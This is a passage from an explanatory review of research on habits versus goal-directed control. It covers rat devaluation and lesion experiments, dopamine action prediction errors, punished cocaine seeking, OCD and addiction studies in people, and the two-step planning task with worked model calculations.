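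Some drugs speed up habit formation. Rats given amphetamine before training ignore devaluation after only a little practice, which is one reason addiction researchers took an interest in these experiments.

### Goal knowledge beneath the habit

An overtrained rat might ignore devaluation because it no longer knows what the lever brings, as Dickinson's explanation suggests. Or it might still know, but a habit overrides that knowledge. The rat behaves the same way in both cases, so researchers studied the brain to tell them apart.

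Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, damaged the dorsolateral striatum, its outer upper part, in one group of rats and then trained them to press for sugar on an interval schedule. Healthy rats given the same training kept pressing after lithium chloride had put them off sugar. The rats with lesions pressed less, although their aversion to sugar was no stronger. In a second experiment, damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum did not have this effect. Yin and colleagues concluded that when the habit system fails, control returns to the goal-directed system.

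The Cardiff team found a similar effect in the prefrontal cortex, using the same two boxes. Rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex remained goal-directed on both levers, even after 500 rewards. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, just above it, ignored devaluation on both levers, even after 50 rewards. All the groups had learned to press equally fast. The experiment was small, with only seven rats in the infralimbic group after the team excluded those with misplaced lesions.

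In both experiments the damage came before the training, so the rats with lesions may never have formed a habit. The experiments therefore can't show whether knowledge of what the lever produced survives habit formation. Coutureau and Killcross, who also ran the Cardiff experiment, provide better evidence in *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats* (2003). They inactivated the region after the habit had formed, and the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. The test delivered no food, so the rats could not have relearned during it what the lever produced and must have kept that knowledge from training.

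Even without any interference in the brain, overtrained rats' pressing can come back under goal-directed control if the test without food goes on long enough, much as happened in the simulations of Keramati and colleagues. The overtrained rat is therefore a clear case of entrenchment, in that it has the right preference and the right knowledge but neither controls what it does.

*Inactivation of prelimbic and infralimbic cortex* (2018) reports that the infralimbic cortex also contributes to well-practised actions that are still goal-directed. A University of Vermont thesis, *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, describes rats that pressed in a goal-directed way in one setting and out of habit in another. Shutting down the infralimbic cortex turned their goal-directed action into a habit, the reverse of the Cardiff result. The region may help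 to select whichever kind of control suits the setting, which would complicate the anatomical account but fit the idea that both kinds remain available.

Patient studies can't provide this evidence because people with OCD or an addiction are studied after years of symptoms and often treatment. A difference in their brains could therefore be a cause or a result of the disorder. With rats, an experimenter decides which animals get the lesion and counts every reward they earn, and so can produce the same failure on a devaluation test in two ways. Healthy rats failed after 500 rewards had built up a habit, while rats with prelimbic damage failed after 50 because they lacked part of the brain needed for goal-directed control. A patient who fails the test could resemble either group.

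### A dopamine signal for repetition

Lesion studies can show which brain regions habits depend on, but not what trains a habit. If habits are value-free, the brain needs a signal that strengthens an action simply because the animal took it. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports such a signal in mice.

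The mice heard a burst of overlapping tones and went to the left or right port, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. Correct choices earned a reward. Greenstreet and colleagues were looking for an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.9, turning left produces an error of 0.1, whether or not a reward follows. The choice kernel described earlier learns from the same quantity.

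Dopamine in the tail of the striatum behaved like this error. It rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it rose less as the mouse learned which movement went with which sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement produced a larger rise again. Rewards that were bigger or smaller than expected made no significant difference. Dopamine in another part of the striatum did follow reward, as the older theory predicts.

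Greenstreet and colleagues tested whether the signal drives learning by using light to trigger extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum as the mice made a choice. Over the session, the mice increasingly favoured the side they had been choosing when the light came on. The light did not change the choice in progress, so it was not just pushing them to one side. It had no effect if it came on at the time of the reward, and the mice did not seek out a place where they received it, so they don't seem to have found it pleasant.

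Repetition alone can't discover a good action. In simulations, a learner that used only action prediction errors kept repeating its initial random choices. When Greenstreet and colleagues combined it with a reward-based learner, the pair learned faster than the reward-based learner alone. They then let the reward-based learner's action preferences fade once rewards had become predictable, and the repetition learner gradually took over without needing a separate arbitration process.

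Control seemed to shift the same way in the mice. Interfering with the tail of the striatum hardly affected their choices early in training, but had a growing effect once they were getting more than about 65 percent of them right.

This is the most direct evidence so far that brains can learn actions without using their value. It doesn't show that the mice had formed habits, because the task kept rewarding the actions they repeated. A devaluation test would have to show that they continued when they no longer wanted the reward. It is also unclear how this signal relates to the dopamine response to threats in the same region. Such learning could last a long time, since links between a stimulus and an action in the corresponding part of the primate brain can survive more than 100 days without reward.

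### Cocaine seeking under punishment

In the experiments described so far, animals that acted on an outdated habit wasted little more than effort. Experiments on compulsion add a punishment, usually an electric shock to the feet, and often use cocaine as the reward.

In 2004 Louk Vanderschuren and Barry Everitt trained rats to press a "seeking" lever to gain access to a "taking" lever, which delivered cocaine into a vein. They then presented a signal that the rats had learned elsewhere to associate with shock. Rats with moderate experience of cocaine largely stopped seeking it while the signal was on, but rats with long experience continued as before. Rats that worked for sugar stopped whether their experience was moderate or long. The experiment did not test punishment, because the signal made the rats afraid but seeking cocaine did not cause a shock.

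In *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat* (2004), Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza trained rats to poke their noses into a hole for cocaine, then tested whether they would continue when the response was also punished with a shock. After long experience with the drug, only a small proportion of the rats continued despite the shocks, worked harder for each dose and kept trying when no drug was available. These behaviours resemble three of the diagnostic criteria for addiction, and they strongly predicted relapse after withdrawal.

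Pelloux, Everitt and Dickinson (2007), in *Compulsive drug seeking by rats under punishment*, saw a problem with delivering the shock and the cocaine together. An animal that repeatedly gets a shock just before a reward can come to find the shock less unpleasant. The rats that resisted punishment also worked hardest for cocaine, so the drug may have reduced the unpleasantness of the shock more for them than for the other rats.

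Pelloux and colleagues therefore separated the two. They used the seeking and taking levers again, but in the punishment phase half of the rounds, chosen at random, ended in a brief shock and no access to cocaine. The other half led to cocaine as usual. The experiment included 21 rats with long cocaine experience and 19 with moderate experience, two similar but smaller groups that worked for sugar, and a control group that lost half of its cocaine rounds without any shocks. The rats on cocaine could also poke their noses into a tray for sugar, so the researchers could check whether the shocks suppressed only cocaine seeking or everything the rats did.

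Punishment reduced seeking in rats with moderate experience, whether they worked for cocaine or sugar. Rats with long cocaine experience resisted punishment more on average, but this was entirely because of a subgroup that slowed down little or not at all, while the rest still responded. Long experience with sugar produced no extra resistance. As in the experiment by Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues, a long history of drug use made some animals persist, and most of the risk seemed to depend on differences between individuals.

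In later experiments with the same two levers, rats gave up punished cocaine more readily when they could work for sugar instead. Some still persisted, but those that stopped would have looked more compulsive if the cage had offered only the drug.

### Why punishment resistance is not the same as habit

The devaluation test makes the reward worthless, whereas punishment leaves it as desirable as before but adds an unpleasant consequence that the animal experiences repeatedly.

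A rat that plans perfectly could keep seeking cocaine despite punishment. Suppose cocaine is worth 10 to a rat, sugar is worth 4 and a shock is worth −6. If half the rounds end in reward and half in shock, a round of cocaine seeking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average, and a round of sugar seeking is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the rat should give up sugar and keep seeking cocaine.

A model-free rat would eventually do the same. Its cached value for seeking cocaine would start at 10 and fall towards 2, so it would persist. Its cached value for seeking sugar would fall from 4 towards −1, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it would stop after about 16 rounds. The two rats differ only in how soon they stop seeking sugar, so persistence with cocaine over several days of punishment is very weak evidence of which kind of control a rat is using.

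Shocks would not weaken a value-free habit. But if repetition alone were enough to create one, the rats with long sugar training should have resisted punishment too, and they did not. The result is also hard to explain with Redish's model. The model protects a drug's cached value from any harm that arrives with the drug, but in the experiment by Pelloux and colleagues, the shocks came in rounds without cocaine. The value should have dropped in those rounds, even if it rose again in the others.

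Some direct evidence indicates that rats seek cocaine in a goal-directed way, at least at first. Pelloux and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats learned separately that the taking lever no longer delivered cocaine. They immediately pressed the seeking lever less, which means they knew what it was for. Other research suggests that cocaine seeking becomes habitual after long training on interval schedules, and the resistant rats had had such training. The punishment results don't show whether these rats' seeking was goal-directed or habitual. Finding out would require a devaluation test on the same animals.

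A recent experiment gives further reason to doubt that compulsion must come from habit. Post-mortem and brain-imaging studies have found inflammation in the striatum of people with OCD and addiction. Abiero, Gladding and colleagues (*Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*, 2025) imitated this inflammation in rats by injecting a bacterial toxin into the dorsomedial striatum, a region needed for goal-directed control. If compulsion results from weakened planning, one might expect the injection to make habits more likely.

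Inflammation made habits less likely. Abiero and colleagues trained 41 rats to press a single lever for sugar on interval schedules, which normally produces a habit. They then used lithium chloride to put some of the rats off sugar. Healthy rats that had gone off sugar still pressed about as much as healthy rats that liked it. Rats with inflammation pressed less if they had gone off sugar, so they were still acting for the outcome. The difference between the healthy and inflamed rats was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

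The inflamed rats were also more motivated, and kept pressing for longer in a separate test where each reward required five more presses than the last. Abiero and colleagues argue that this higher motivation cannot explain the main result, because it usually speeds up habit formation. Their tissue analysis suggests that astrocytes, cells that support and influence neurons, were involved. Rats with more astrocytes in the inflamed region adjusted their choices more closely to the value of the outcome. When the researchers activated a signalling pathway in the astrocytes of other rats, those rats stopped responding to devaluation, so astrocytes can evidently either strengthen or weaken goal-directed control.

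Abiero and colleagues show that a brain change associated with compulsive disorders can prevent a habit from forming. They suggest that some people with these disorders may be pursuing a goal, such as the drug or a moment of relief, too single-mindedly. They don't claim to have modelled either disorder, and the inflammation in their rats was weeks old, whereas patients may have had theirs for years. The rats also never faced punishment, so the experiment doesn't show that inflammation makes an animal compulsive.

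Experiments on rats miss much of what makes human compulsion puzzling. Rats cannot report that they feel driven to press a lever, or that they know they would be better off stopping. Nor can anyone tell them that their goal has changed, as a doctor can tell a patient or a user can tell an AI agent. Even Adams's finding, that extra training strengthens habits, may be harder to reproduce in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) gave healthy volunteers extra training in five experiments, and it did not strengthen habits in any of them.

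## Habit experiments in people with OCD and addiction

Experimenters can't easily make people ill, so in human devaluation tests they unplug a source of electric shocks, tell volunteers that a prize is no longer worth anything, or let them eat their fill of a snack.

The *slips-of-action task* takes the last approach. A volunteer sees a closed box on a screen with a fruit pictured on its door, say grapes, and presses a left or right key. The correct key reveals a prize inside, say cherries, and earns points, while the wrong key reveals an empty box. The volunteer learns the correct key for each of six boxes. Before each round of the test, a screen shows all six prizes for ten seconds with two of them crossed out. The closed boxes then appear for one second each. The volunteer should press the usual key if the prize inside is still valuable and do nothing if it was crossed out. Pressing a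 key for a crossed-out prize loses a point and is called a slip of action. Since the doors stay shut, the volunteer has to remember both that the grapes box holds cherries and that cherries were crossed out.

Claire Gillan and colleagues were the first to use the task with people who had OCD, in *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning* (2011). They trained 21 patients and 30 healthy volunteers, and 20 from each group took the slips test. The patients learned the keys about as well as the volunteers. They got 72 percent right during training, and the volunteers got 77 percent. In the test, the two groups responded equally often for valuable prizes, but patients responded to 64 percent of the boxes with devalued prizes, compared with 40 percent for volunteers. Patients with more severe symptoms slipped more.

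On a questionnaire, the patients remembered which key went with each box but knew less than healthy volunteers about the prizes inside, scoring 0.78 out of 2 compared with 1.43. The patients who knew least about the prizes made the most slips.

Poor knowledge of what was in the boxes might be enough to explain the difference between the groups. Suppose that people who know what is in a box always respond correctly, and that people who don't know press as often as they do for valuable prizes. Given the questionnaire scores, patients would then respond to about 47 percent of the devalued boxes and healthy volunteers to about 21 percent. The predicted gap of 26 points is close to the actual gap of 24. Both groups slipped more often than this calculation predicts, but by similar amounts, so whatever caused the extra slips need not have been stronger in the patients.

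A strong habit could itself lead people to stop noticing the results of their actions. Gillan and Robbins think this is unlikely to be the main explanation in OCD, because patients also have trouble with decisions that give them no chance to form a habit.

One patient, who had lived with OCD for 31 years, told the researchers that the boxes came too quickly for him to do everything at once. He said that after trying at first, "I just focused on getting the buttons right." His presses count as habitual in this task, but he seems to have deliberately settled for an easier goal. Medication effects are also hard to rule out, since 19 of the 21 patients were taking psychiatric drugs.

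### Avoiding a shock that can no longer happen

People with OCD usually perform compulsions to prevent something bad rather than to gain a reward. For this reason, Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues taught 25 patients and 25 healthy volunteers to avoid electric shocks to their wrists in *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014). A warning picture showed which wrist was about to get a shock, and participants could prevent it by pressing the correct foot pedal in time. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the stimulator, so participants no longer had any reason to respond to its warning.

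After a few practice trials, both groups could hold back the unnecessary response. After another 30 trials with each warning, the patients made it more often than the healthy volunteers. Poor knowledge can't explain the difference this time, because the two groups knew equally well what each warning meant and gave similar ratings of how likely a shock was. People who kept pressing tended to report an urge to do so.

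But pressing the pedal unnecessarily has almost no downside, so even a slight suspicion that the wire was still live could justify it. The similar ratings are evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out, because two people who see the same small risk may differ in how much they want to avoid it. In the fruit game, by contrast, an unnecessary press loses a point.

In *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), researchers repeated the shock task with 37 patients and 33 healthy volunteers in a brain scanner. They classed 15 of the patients as having formed a habit because they responded at least once to the warning for the disconnected wrist. These patients had more activity than the other 22 in the caudate, the human counterpart of the dorsomedial striatum, which rats need for goal-directed control. The researchers found no such difference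 in the putamen, which corresponds to the part of the striatum that rats need to form habits. They concluded that the patients' habits probably came from a problem with goal-directed control.

This conclusion assumes that an overactive region works badly. In their 2016 review, Gillan and colleagues acknowledge that people often take greater activity to mean better performance. They argue that OCD is different, because provoking symptoms often increases activity in the caudate and successful treatment reduces it. But they also say it is unclear whether the overactivity makes people prone to OCD or results from a lifetime with it. The rats with inflammation in the dorsomedial striatum, described in the previous section, became more goal-directed, so a disturbance in this region could make behavior either more or less goal-directed.

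Later work also found persistence in people who understood the task. Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, report that when an outcome stopped depending on an action, patients' behavior did not match what they knew about the action's effect. People can also persist without a diagnosis. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (2025) describes an online avoidance task that used unpleasant sounds in place of shocks. After overtraining, nearly half of the participants kept responding to warnings that no longer mattered. Their persistence was unrelated to how well they had learned or understood the task, but those who persisted more reported stronger urges to respond.

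### Rewards and shocks in cocaine dependence

In 2016 Karen Ersche and colleagues reported in *Science* on 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 healthy volunteers. Science in the Classroom has an annotated version of the paper, *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*. Everyone did a slips-of-action task, with animals instead of fruit, and a shock-avoidance task.

In the reward task, the cocaine group learned less well than the healthy group. They responded about as often for valuable prizes but much more often for devalued ones. Poor memory or self-control might have caused these slips, so the researchers added a control task in which they told participants which pictures to respond to. The cocaine group did worse on that task too, but the difference in slips remained after accounting for this.

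In the shock task, people dependent on cocaine showed almost the opposite pattern to people with OCD. They were worse than healthy volunteers at avoiding shocks that were still coming, even though their skin responses showed that they had learned to fear the warnings. Once one wrist was disconnected, they made about as many unnecessary responses as the volunteers, and extra training did not change this.

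If cocaine users formed habits more readily in general, one might expect them to do so in both tasks, but they had made fewer successful avoidance responses and so had less practice at the response that was supposed to become a habit. Ersche and colleagues suggest that they were less motivated to avoid harm, and therefore doubt that punishment works as a treatment for cocaine addiction.

Cocaine addiction accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in slips on the reward task. Adding other factors, including poor learning during training and stressful life events, raised the explained variation to 31 percent. Poor learning was the strongest predictor. Ersche and colleagues accept that the slips could come from weak goal-directed control or from stronger habit learning.

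### Excess habit or weak goal-directed control

The two explanations make different predictions beyond the devaluation test. If habits are unusually strong, patients should differ from other people mainly after a lot of repetition, and the difference should involve the putamen. If goal-directed control is weak, patients should also have trouble with unfamiliar decisions and with learning what their actions cause.

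Most of the evidence on OCD points to weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits. The patients in the fruit game knew too little about the prizes, and the 2011 paper says that its data don't show exaggerated habit formation. In their review, Gillan and colleagues cite two experiments, one using the two-step task, in which patients were poor at predicting the results of their choices even though the tasks did not involve repeating the same response.

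The main evidence for excess habit is that patients in the 2014 shock experiment differed from healthy volunteers only after overtraining. De Wit and colleagues suggest instead that both groups may have formed equally strong habits during the extra training, but that only the healthy volunteers could override them.

A longer experiment found no sign that people with OCD form habits faster. In *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2024), patients and healthy volunteers practised sequences of actions on a smartphone app every day for a month. Both groups learned equally well and reached the same objective standard of automatic performance. They then chose between a practised sequence and a new one. Both groups adjusted their choices when the amount of money the sequences earned changed, but when the choice was about physical effort, the patients,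 especially those with more compulsive symptoms, clearly preferred the familiar sequences.

The researchers suggest that these patients had come to value the familiar sequences for their own sake. The patients also used the app more than they had to and reported some relief from their symptoms afterwards. If the suggestion is right, their persistence was goal-directed, but towards a goal the experimenter had not set. Compulsions outside the laboratory could be goal-directed in the same way. Handwashing may bring immediate relief from anxiety even when it prevents no disease, and the experiments with fruit and shocks did not devalue that relief.

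In addiction, both explanations may be partly right. Gillan and colleagues' review describes a study in which people recovering from alcohol dependence played the fruit game in a scanner. These participants knew less than healthy volunteers about which action earned which prize. They had less activity in a frontal region involved in goal-directed control and more in the posterior putamen. The review concludes that repeated drug use probably strengthens habits while goal-directed control declines.

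It is harder to say whether the weak control or the disorder comes first. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Guo, Neo and McNaughton, 2026), a review of OCD research, reports that difficulties in adapting to change persist after patients recover and also occur in close relatives who don't have OCD. That suggests a vulnerability that precedes the symptoms, although the reviewed tasks mostly measure kinds of flexibility that the devaluation test does not.

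### Trying to create habits in healthy volunteers

If the devaluation test can detect strong habits in people, giving healthy volunteers more training should make them fail it, as it did with Adams's rats. Before 2018, only one experiment had shown this. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but the pressing of those who had trained for three days was less affected.

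de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect, twice by repeating Tricomi's experiment as closely as they could.

| What lost its value | People | Shortest training | Longest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock to one wrist | 74 | 2 trials per warning | 33 trials per warning |
| Loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4 trials per warning | 96 trials per warning |
| Coins in a slips-of-action task | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture |
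| Snack (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Snack (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In every experiment, people responded less for the devalued outcome, and the amount of training made no reliable difference to the size of the drop. In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials per warning seemed slightly less sensitive to devaluation than those with 4, but those with 96 did not. In the slips-of-action task, volunteers did almost equally well with pictures they had practised for one day and pictures they had practised for three.

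Several things could explain these failures. Three days may be too short, since habits in daily life took an average of 66 days to form in one diary study, with a range from 18 to 254. In the first three experiments, people chose between two responses, and having a choice seems to protect rats from forming habits. Volunteers in the repeats of Tricomi's experiment were reminded every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more food, whereas Tricomi's volunteers heard this only on the first day. The original volunteers were also in a noisy scanner, which may have been stressful.

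Eva Pool and colleagues also found a possible role for stress in a larger, preregistered study published in 2022. Four laboratories trained volunteers for different lengths of time. Overall, training length had no significant effect on habits. In an exploratory analysis, people who reported little stress seemed to become more habitual with longer training, while highly stressed people were habitual even after moderate training. The researchers did not set out to test that pattern, so it needs to be confirmed.

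Robert Hardwick and colleagues used time pressure to look for habits that people had formed but could suppress. In their 2019 experiment, volunteers spent four days practising which key to press for each symbol. The researchers then changed some of the correct keys. The volunteers learned the new rule easily and followed it when they had enough time, but they often pressed the old key when they had to respond within about 300 to 600 milliseconds. More practice made the old response available sooner, so volunteers were more likely to press the old key by mistake.

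Hardwick and colleagues concluded that a familiar symbol makes a person prepare the practised response, and that a goal-directed response can replace it before the person moves. A habit can therefore exist without showing in behaviour. The slips-of-action task might miss such habits because it gives people a full second to respond. However, the experiment changed which response was correct instead of devaluing an outcome. It therefore shows that an old response can compete with a new one, but not that the old response would persist after the loss of its reward.

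This is good evidence that practice creates habits in people, and as in the model of Daw and colleagues, both kinds of control are active at the same time. This also offers a way to tell the two explanations of compulsion apart. If patients have unusually strong habits, the old response should be ready sooner or be harder to replace, whereas if their goal-directed control is weak, the old response should appear at the usual time but the correct one should arrive late or not at all.

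De Wit and colleagues think the failure to produce habits through training suggests that existing devaluation tests mainly measure goal-directed control. If so, a patient who fails one is more likely to have weak goal-directed control than a strong habit. But a test that misses habits formed over thousands of key presses can't rule out habits in someone who has washed their hands compulsively for years.

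### Addiction as a choice made in distress

Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, argues that addicted people are mostly acting on their goals, contrary to what both explanations so far assume. On this account, people take drugs because they expect them to be valuable, and distress, pain or withdrawal can raise that value until it temporarily outweighs the wish to stay abstinent.

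Suppose staying abstinent is worth 5 to someone and the drug is usually worth 3. If a bad evening raises the drug's value to 8, the person will take it, and may sincerely regret it the next morning when its value is back to 3. A planner with perfect knowledge would make the same choices. An observer who asked about the person's goals only in the morning might conclude that the drug taking was a habit.

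Hogarth cites experiments in which people choose between earning a drug and earning another reward. More severely dependent people choose the drug more often. When experimenters reduce the drug's value, for instance by letting smokers smoke as much as they want or by showing health warnings, people choose it less, even while the test delivers no rewards. This meets the devaluation test's criterion for goal-directed behaviour. Putting people in a bad mood can raise drug choice. In one experiment with smokers who had recently smoked as much as they wanted, those put in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, as expected, but a bad mood counteracted this reduction.

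Habit theory predicts that severely dependent people will be less sensitive to a drop in the drug's value. According to *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* (2020), four studies tested this prediction and none confirmed it. Hogarth adds that most human studies have not found that drug users are more prone to habit. He attributes the exceptions to participants losing interest in the task and so failing to learn what each action earned. He also argues that animals that keep seeking a drug despite punishment do so because they value it highly, as a goal-directed rat would in the previous section's example of cocaine and shocks.

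The null results are weaker evidence against habit theory than they appear. They come from the same general kind of test that failed to detect overtrained habits in healthy people, and an explicit choice between two rewards probably encourages people to think about what they want. But Hogarth also cites the finding that people choose a drug less often when it loses value, which is positive evidence that drug choices are goal-directed, at least in the laboratory.

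Researchers who support a role for habit have a partial answer to Hogarth's explanation of the exceptions. *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation* (2019) reports that cocaine users' slower learning was not enough to account for their tendency towards habit. It adds that people with OCD show a similar tendency on this task even though they learn the correct responses normally. The answer is only partial because Hogarth's explanation concerns knowledge of outcomes, and people can learn which key to press without learning what it earns, as the OCD patients in the fruit game did.

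Experiments with rats provide a more direct challenge. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* (2023) combines punishment with the devaluation test that Pelloux and colleagues did not run, using satiety to devalue the cocaine. Rats that resisted punishment also tended to have inflexible habits. This association can't show that habit caused the rats to persist, but it is hard to explain if resistant rats simply value cocaine more.

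### Persisting after someone explains the mistake

A study from UNSW Sydney points to a kind of persistence that seems to involve neither habit nor a strong desire for the reward. *Knowing better, doing worse* (Gilbert, 2025) describes how Philip Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues had 267 people from 24 countries play an online game. Players clicked on one of two planets, each of which led to a spaceship, and one of the ships sometimes stole some of their points. After several rounds, the researchers told everyone which planet led to which ship and which ship stole points.

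About 26 percent of players had already worked out which planet to avoid. Another 47 percent had not, but changed their behaviour after the explanation. The remaining 27 percent, whom the researchers called "compulsive", still chose that planet. When players repeated the game six months later, most showed the same pattern. Earlier studies with Australian psychology students had found similar proportions.

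If the persistent players had been acting out of habit, we would expect them to name the better strategy when asked. Instead, they often said the strategy they had been using was best. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel argues that they failed to connect their actions with the punishment, and then failed to use the explanation to change their strategy. Alternatively, some players may have justified their behaviour after the fact, much as Gillan and Robbins suggest people with OCD do.

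"Compulsive" describes how these players behaved in the game and does not mean they had a disorder. They also differ from patients who say their compulsions are senseless but feel unable to stop. The study is more useful as a warning that people given correct information may not use it to plan.

Habit theorists and their critics agree that patients persist in behaviour that harms them, and researchers have reproduced some of that persistence in the laboratory, most consistently in people with OCD. The cause is still unsettled. Patients may not know what an action leads to, or may fail to use that knowledge. They may be pursuing something the experimenter didn't devalue, such as relief from distress. Or they may know what to do and want to do it, but a strong habit triggers the old response first. Better information should help most in the first case and more time to respond should help most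 in the third, but neither would help much in the second. A devaluation test for machines would have to distinguish the same three causes.

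## The two-step task and what it measures

A devaluation test gives one result per person, after the learning is over. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, point out that such a test can't show how the learning produced that result. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, had already described the two-step task, a game that lets researchers look for both kinds of control in every choice a person makes. It became the most common way to estimate how much people plan.

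### One round of the game

Daw and colleagues had seventeen adults each play 201 rounds of the task in a brain scanner. A round starts with a choice between two Tibetan characters, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70 percent of the time (a common transition) and to a blue screen the other 30 percent (a rare transition). For B, the odds are reversed. Each screen shows two more characters, and the player picks one and either wins money or gets nothing. The chances of winning with these four characters drift slowly and separately between 25 and 75 percent, so players have to keep learning. The players were told that each first choice led mostly to one of the screens and that these odds would stay fixed, but they had to learn which choice usually led to which screen.

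Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen through a rare transition, and wins a reward. A model-free learner raises the cached value of A, because choosing A ended in a reward, and tends to choose A again. A planner raises its estimate of the blue screen's value and tends to switch to B, which leads there more often. If the rare transition ends in no reward, the model-free learner tends to switch to B, while the planner tends to stay with A.

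How often a player repeats the first choice therefore depends on what happened in the round before:

| Previous round | Model-free learner repeats | Planner repeats | A mixture repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Often | Often | Most often |
| Rare transition, reward | Often | Seldom | In between |
| Common transition, no reward | Seldom | Seldom | Least often |
| Rare transition, no reward | Seldom | Often | In between |

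Researchers usually reduce these four rates to two scores. The model-free score is how much more often a player repeats a choice after a reward than after no reward, averaged over common and rare transitions. The model-based score is how much bigger that difference is after common transitions than after rare ones. If a player's rates, in the order of the table, are 80, 70, 55 and 65 percent, reward raises repetition from an average of 60 percent to 75 percent, so the model-free score is 15 points. The difference is 25 points after common transitions and 5 after rare ones, so the model-based score is 20 points.

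### From choices to a value of w

The two scores use only the previous round. Researchers fit the hybrid model to use the whole history of a player's choices. The model needs a planned value and a cached value for each first choice.

A planner works out the value of a first choice from where it leads. If the best option on the pink screen is worth 0.4 and the best option on the blue screen is worth 0.8, then

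A: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

B: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68

Suppose the cached values start out equal to the planned ones, 0.52 for A and 0.68 for B. The player tries A anyway, lands on the blue screen, picks the better option there and wins a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, that option's value rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The planned values become 0.55 for A and 0.75 for B, so B's lead grows from 0.16 to 0.20. But the cached value of A rises halfway from 0.52 to 1, to 0.76, while B's stays at 0.68, so A now has the higher cached value.

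The hybrid model combines them with the formula from the earlier examples:

Q = w × planned value + (1 − w) × cached value

Here the combined value of B is higher as long as w is above about 0.29. Real players don't always take the option with the higher value, so the model turns the difference into a probability:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[Q(B) − Q(A)]))

The number β sets how consistently the player follows the values. With β at 5, a pure planner (w = 1) would have a 73 percent chance of choosing B next, and a pure model-free learner (w = 0) would have a 40 percent chance. Choosing B would therefore be slight evidence of planning.

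Researchers estimate w by maximum likelihood. They try a value for w and for each of the model's other parameters, calculate the probability of each choice the player made, and multiply these probabilities. A computer then searches for the values that make the product as large as possible. The other parameters include the learning rates and a tendency to repeat the last first-stage choice regardless of reward. That tendency resembles a value-free habit, except that it depends only on the previous round's choice.

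Because w is a share, it can't distinguish strong cached values from weak planning. A person whose choices depend on planned values with a strength of 2 and on cached values with a strength of 3 has a w of 0.4, as does a person with strengths of 4 and 6.

### People seem to do both

Daw and colleagues found signs of both kinds of learning. Reward made players more likely to repeat a choice, but the effect depended on the transition. The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the players fell between 0.29 and 0.59. For the group, the hybrid model described the choices better than planning or model-free learning alone.

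The researchers found no trend towards habit over the session, and they had designed the game to prevent one. In the theory that gives control to the less uncertain system, practice shifts control towards cached values because those values settle. In this game the odds of reward keep drifting, so the cached values never settle.

The scanner results were harder to interpret. Activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers associate with model-free prediction errors, seemed to reflect planned values as well. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain might use planned values to train its cached responses, which would let it memorise the results of planning and act on them later without planning again. Other researchers have since attributed the result to flaws in the analysis. When they analysed the signal differently, they found no model-free prediction errors in that region.

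Demands on attention and memory lower the model-based score. *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning* (Donegan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people planned less when they had to hold other things in mind, and the size of the drop depended on their working memory. Gillan and colleagues cite another in which people with stronger stress responses showed less model-based learning but no change in model-free learning. Both results are to be expected if the score measures something effortful, and they suggest that w can fall without cached values becoming stronger.

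### Stored responses that look like planning

The task relies on the assumption that a model-free learner stores one value for A and one for B. Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated learners that store something slightly more sophisticated in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015).

One of them treats the last result as a cue. It remembers which screen it reached and whether it won there, and learns by trial and error which first choice tends to win after each of the four combinations. It learns to choose A after a win on the pink screen and B after a win on the blue screen. It then follows these rules without looking ahead or needing to know that A usually leads to pink. Yet it switches after a rewarded rare transition, just as a planner would. A second learner estimates which screen is currently more likely to give a reward and has a fixed first choice for each screen.

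These rules are more like habits than plans, because a familiar situation triggers a set response. Making the pink screen's prize worthless would not, by itself, change the rule of choosing A after a win on pink.

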